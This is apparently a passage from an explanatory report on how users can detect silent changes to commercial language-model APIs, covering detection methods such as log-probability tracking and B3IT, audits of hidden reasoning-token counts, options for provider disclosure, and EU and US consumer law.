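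In tests on slightly altered open models, the log-probability method scored a changed model higher than an unchanged one 91.5% of the time, compared with 67.0% for the distance test. At GPT-4.1's prices, checking an endpoint every hour would cost $0.14 a year with log probabilities and $146 with the distance test.

Chauvin and colleagues then monitored 189 commercial endpoints for more than four months and found 37 suspected changes, 34 of them in open models. They counted only cases where S exceeded 1.0, meaning the probabilities changed by a factor of about 2.7 on average, so they could have missed smaller changes. Lambda and Nebius, two of the hosts, declined to share details about suspected changes, and xAI and Fireworks did not reply.

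The study found no suspected changes at OpenAI's 19 endpoints. At the average rate for all providers, there would have been about six over the same monitoring time. This is good evidence that OpenAI kept those models fairly stable for developers, but the study did not test ChatGPT's own harness and default settings.

Only 23% of the endpoints that Chauvin and colleagues could reach on OpenRouter returned log probabilities. Cai and colleagues report that Anthropic's API did not offer them in March 2025. The method can also miss reduced effort, because a provider could shorten replies by making the token that ends a text more likely without affecting the first token. Chauvin and colleagues consider such changes rare.

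Chauvin, Lalanne and colleagues (2026), in *Token-Efficient Change Detection in LLM APIs*, developed a method called B3IT that needs only text. It looks for prompts to which two different first tokens are almost exactly tied. Near a temperature of zero, the server almost always picks the most likely token, so even a tiny change in the model can break the tie. If the raw scores of two tokens differ by g, the chance of picking the higher one is

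p = 1 / (1 + e^(−g/T))

where T is the temperature. Suppose an update changes g from 0 to 0.02. At a temperature of 1, p rises only from 50% to 50.5%. At 0.005, it rises to 98%.

B3IT sends five tied prompts three times each. An unchanged model will give the same token all three times for a given prompt about a quarter of the time, but it will do so for all five prompts in only about one check in a thousand.

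Chauvin and colleagues checked 53 endpoints daily for 23 days and found eight lasting changes. Together AI's public changelog confirms one of them, in which the company redirected requests for a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to a newer one with 14 billion. The company had announced this change, and the new model was larger, so finding a change is not evidence that a provider made it without notice or to save money.

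The monitored endpoints were mostly cheap, averaging $1.20 per million output tokens, compared with $20 for Opus 5.5. B3IT also fails when an API doesn't show the beginning of a model's reasoning and offers no way to switch reasoning off. Neither B3IT nor log-probability tracking works in a chat app, where users can't set the temperature.

### Checking the count of hidden reasoning tokens

The provider is usually the only source of a token count for hidden reasoning. Anthropic gives customers the full reasoning text only under an enterprise agreement, according to *The text in Claude Code’s “Extended Thinking” output is not authentic*. Researchers have therefore looked for ways to check the count without the text.

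*Invisible Tokens, Visible Bills* (2025) proposes that an auditor should be able to judge from the prompt, the answer and the reported token count whether the count is reasonable and whether the tokens contributed to the answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) presents PALACE, which estimates the length of the reasoning without access to it. An auditor can use such an estimate to catch an absurd bill, but not to establish the exact count, because some questions need far more reasoning than they appear to.

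*CoIn* (2025) relies on a trusted third-party auditor. The system turns the hidden tokens into numerical fingerprints and combines them in a hash tree, where each entry depends on those below it. If the provider later changes a fingerprint, the entry at the top no longer matches. A tree for 8,000 tokens has about 13 levels, so the auditor can check one fingerprint using only about 13 other entries. CoIn also compares the meaning of the hidden text with the answer to catch filler. It detected inflated counts up to 94.7% of the time.

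*Token Inflation* (2026) argues that such audits can still fail because they check only a proxy for the computation. A provider can manipulate PALACE's estimates by rewriting answers, adding trigger tokens or supplying misleading training data. The paper concludes that a stronger audit would have to tie the reported count to independent evidence of what the model computed.

These methods test whether reported token counts are too high. If a provider cuts reasoning from 8,000 tokens to 2,000 and reports 2,000, the count is correct and the provider passes the audit. The audits would help users detect the cut only if the provider kept reporting 8,000.

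### What providers could disclose

Providers could answer many of these questions themselves. The table compares what each measure would reveal and what it would cost.

| Measure | What users would learn | What could stay hidden | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model name and version on each answer | Routing and switches to a fallback model | Less reasoning by the same model | Small |
| Effort and reasoning tokens on each answer | Changes in the amount of reasoning | Effect on quality, false counts | Small |
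| Fixed versions | Which version they will keep getting | Changes to the harness or servers | Chips for models with few users |
| Change log | Deliberate changes and their dates | Accidents and omissions | Staff time |
| Status notices | Faults the provider has found | Faults it has missed | Staff time, reputation |
| Independent monitoring | Lasting changes in output or test results | Causes, rare faults | From under a dollar to thousands of dollars a year |
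| Secure hardware | Which model and software ran | Whether the answer was good enough | Special equipment, some speed |
| Cryptographic proof | That a particular model produced the answer | Whether the answer was good enough | Minutes of computation |

Showing the model, effort level and token count on each answer offers the most information for the money, because providers already need these details to run and bill their services. In January 2026, OpenAI reduced ChatGPT's thinking time 25 days before it published a release note about the change. If each answer had shown a token count, subscribers could have noticed a substantial cut within days.

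Companies hide reasoning partly to protect their methods, and a count of reasoning tokens reveals much less about those methods than the text does. Users might mistake a lower count for a worse answer, which is a better objection to publishing it. A change log could prevent some of this confusion by giving the count before and after an update, along with test results. Without test results, the log can be as vague as the release note that called medium effort a "sweet spot".

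Fixed versions help developers more than subscribers, whose experience also depends on the harness. Fixed versions can be expensive to maintain because a model with few users runs in small batches. A provider could limit this cost by keeping each version only for a stated period.

Status notices are useful only if they are specific. In *6.1 Sol Degraded Model Performance* (2026), a notice posted on 27 October 2026, OpenAI listed three affected parts of the API and said it was investigating a potential issue, but at first gave no cause or estimate of how many requests were affected. Those omissions are understandable in the first few minutes, but a final notice with the dates, the share of requests affected and the size of the effect would let users compare it with their own logs.

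Secure hardware would let customers verify some claims without trusting the provider's staff. A protected part of the chip can sign a statement identifying the software and model it has loaded, and customers can check the signature. Cai and colleagues consider this promising, but providers would have to adopt it.

Cryptographic proofs can show that an answer came from a particular model without revealing its parameters. One such system, zkLLM, takes several minutes to produce a proof for a model with 13 billion parameters, according to Chauvin and colleagues. That is far too slow for a chat. A newer method, TOPLOC, needs much less computation but still requires the provider's cooperation. Either approach could expose a substituted model, but neither would detect that the genuine model was reasoning less unless the proof also covered its effort setting.

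### What the law requires

The EU's Directive 2019/770 sets rules for digital services supplied to consumers. Article 19 applies when a provider changes a continuing service more than is needed to keep it in line with the contract. The contract must allow the change and give a valid reason for it, the consumer must not pay extra, and the provider must inform the consumer clearly.

If the change harms the consumer's use of the service in more than a minor way, the provider must also give reasonable advance notice in a form the consumer can keep, such as an email. The consumer can then cancel free of charge within 30 days of the notice or the change, whichever is later. This right does not apply if the consumer can keep the unchanged service at no extra cost and it still conforms to the contract.

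A shortage of chips could count as a valid reason, since the directive's introduction mentions adapting a service to an increased number of users. But the provider would still have to inform users of the change. OpenAI's shorter default thinking time in September 2025 would be easier to defend than the cut in January 2026, because OpenAI announced the September change the same day and let subscribers select the earlier level. A court would have to decide whether either change falls under Article 19 and whether its effect was more than minor. A subscriber without a record from before the change would find it hard to prove how large the effect was.

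The United States has no equivalent general rule about changes to digital services. Section 5 of the Federal Trade Commission Act prohibits unfair or deceptive business practices. Under the commission's 1983 policy statement, a claim or omission is deceptive if it is likely to mislead consumers who act reasonably and matters to their decisions. The commission does not have to prove that the company meant to deceive anyone.

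Billing for one model while secretly running a cheaper one would fit this definition well. Lowering a default setting is harder to judge, particularly if the provider announced it. A company's public promises also matter. If Anthropic did reduce quality when its servers were busy, its statement that it never does so could be deceptive. Consumers can't sue under Section 5, but many states have similar laws that let consumers or the state's attorney general sue.

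Arizona's lawsuit against OpenAI over ChatGPT's flattery shows that a state can challenge how a company designs an assistant and what it tells users about that design. A lawsuit over hidden cuts in reasoning would raise a similar question about what the company should have told its customers.
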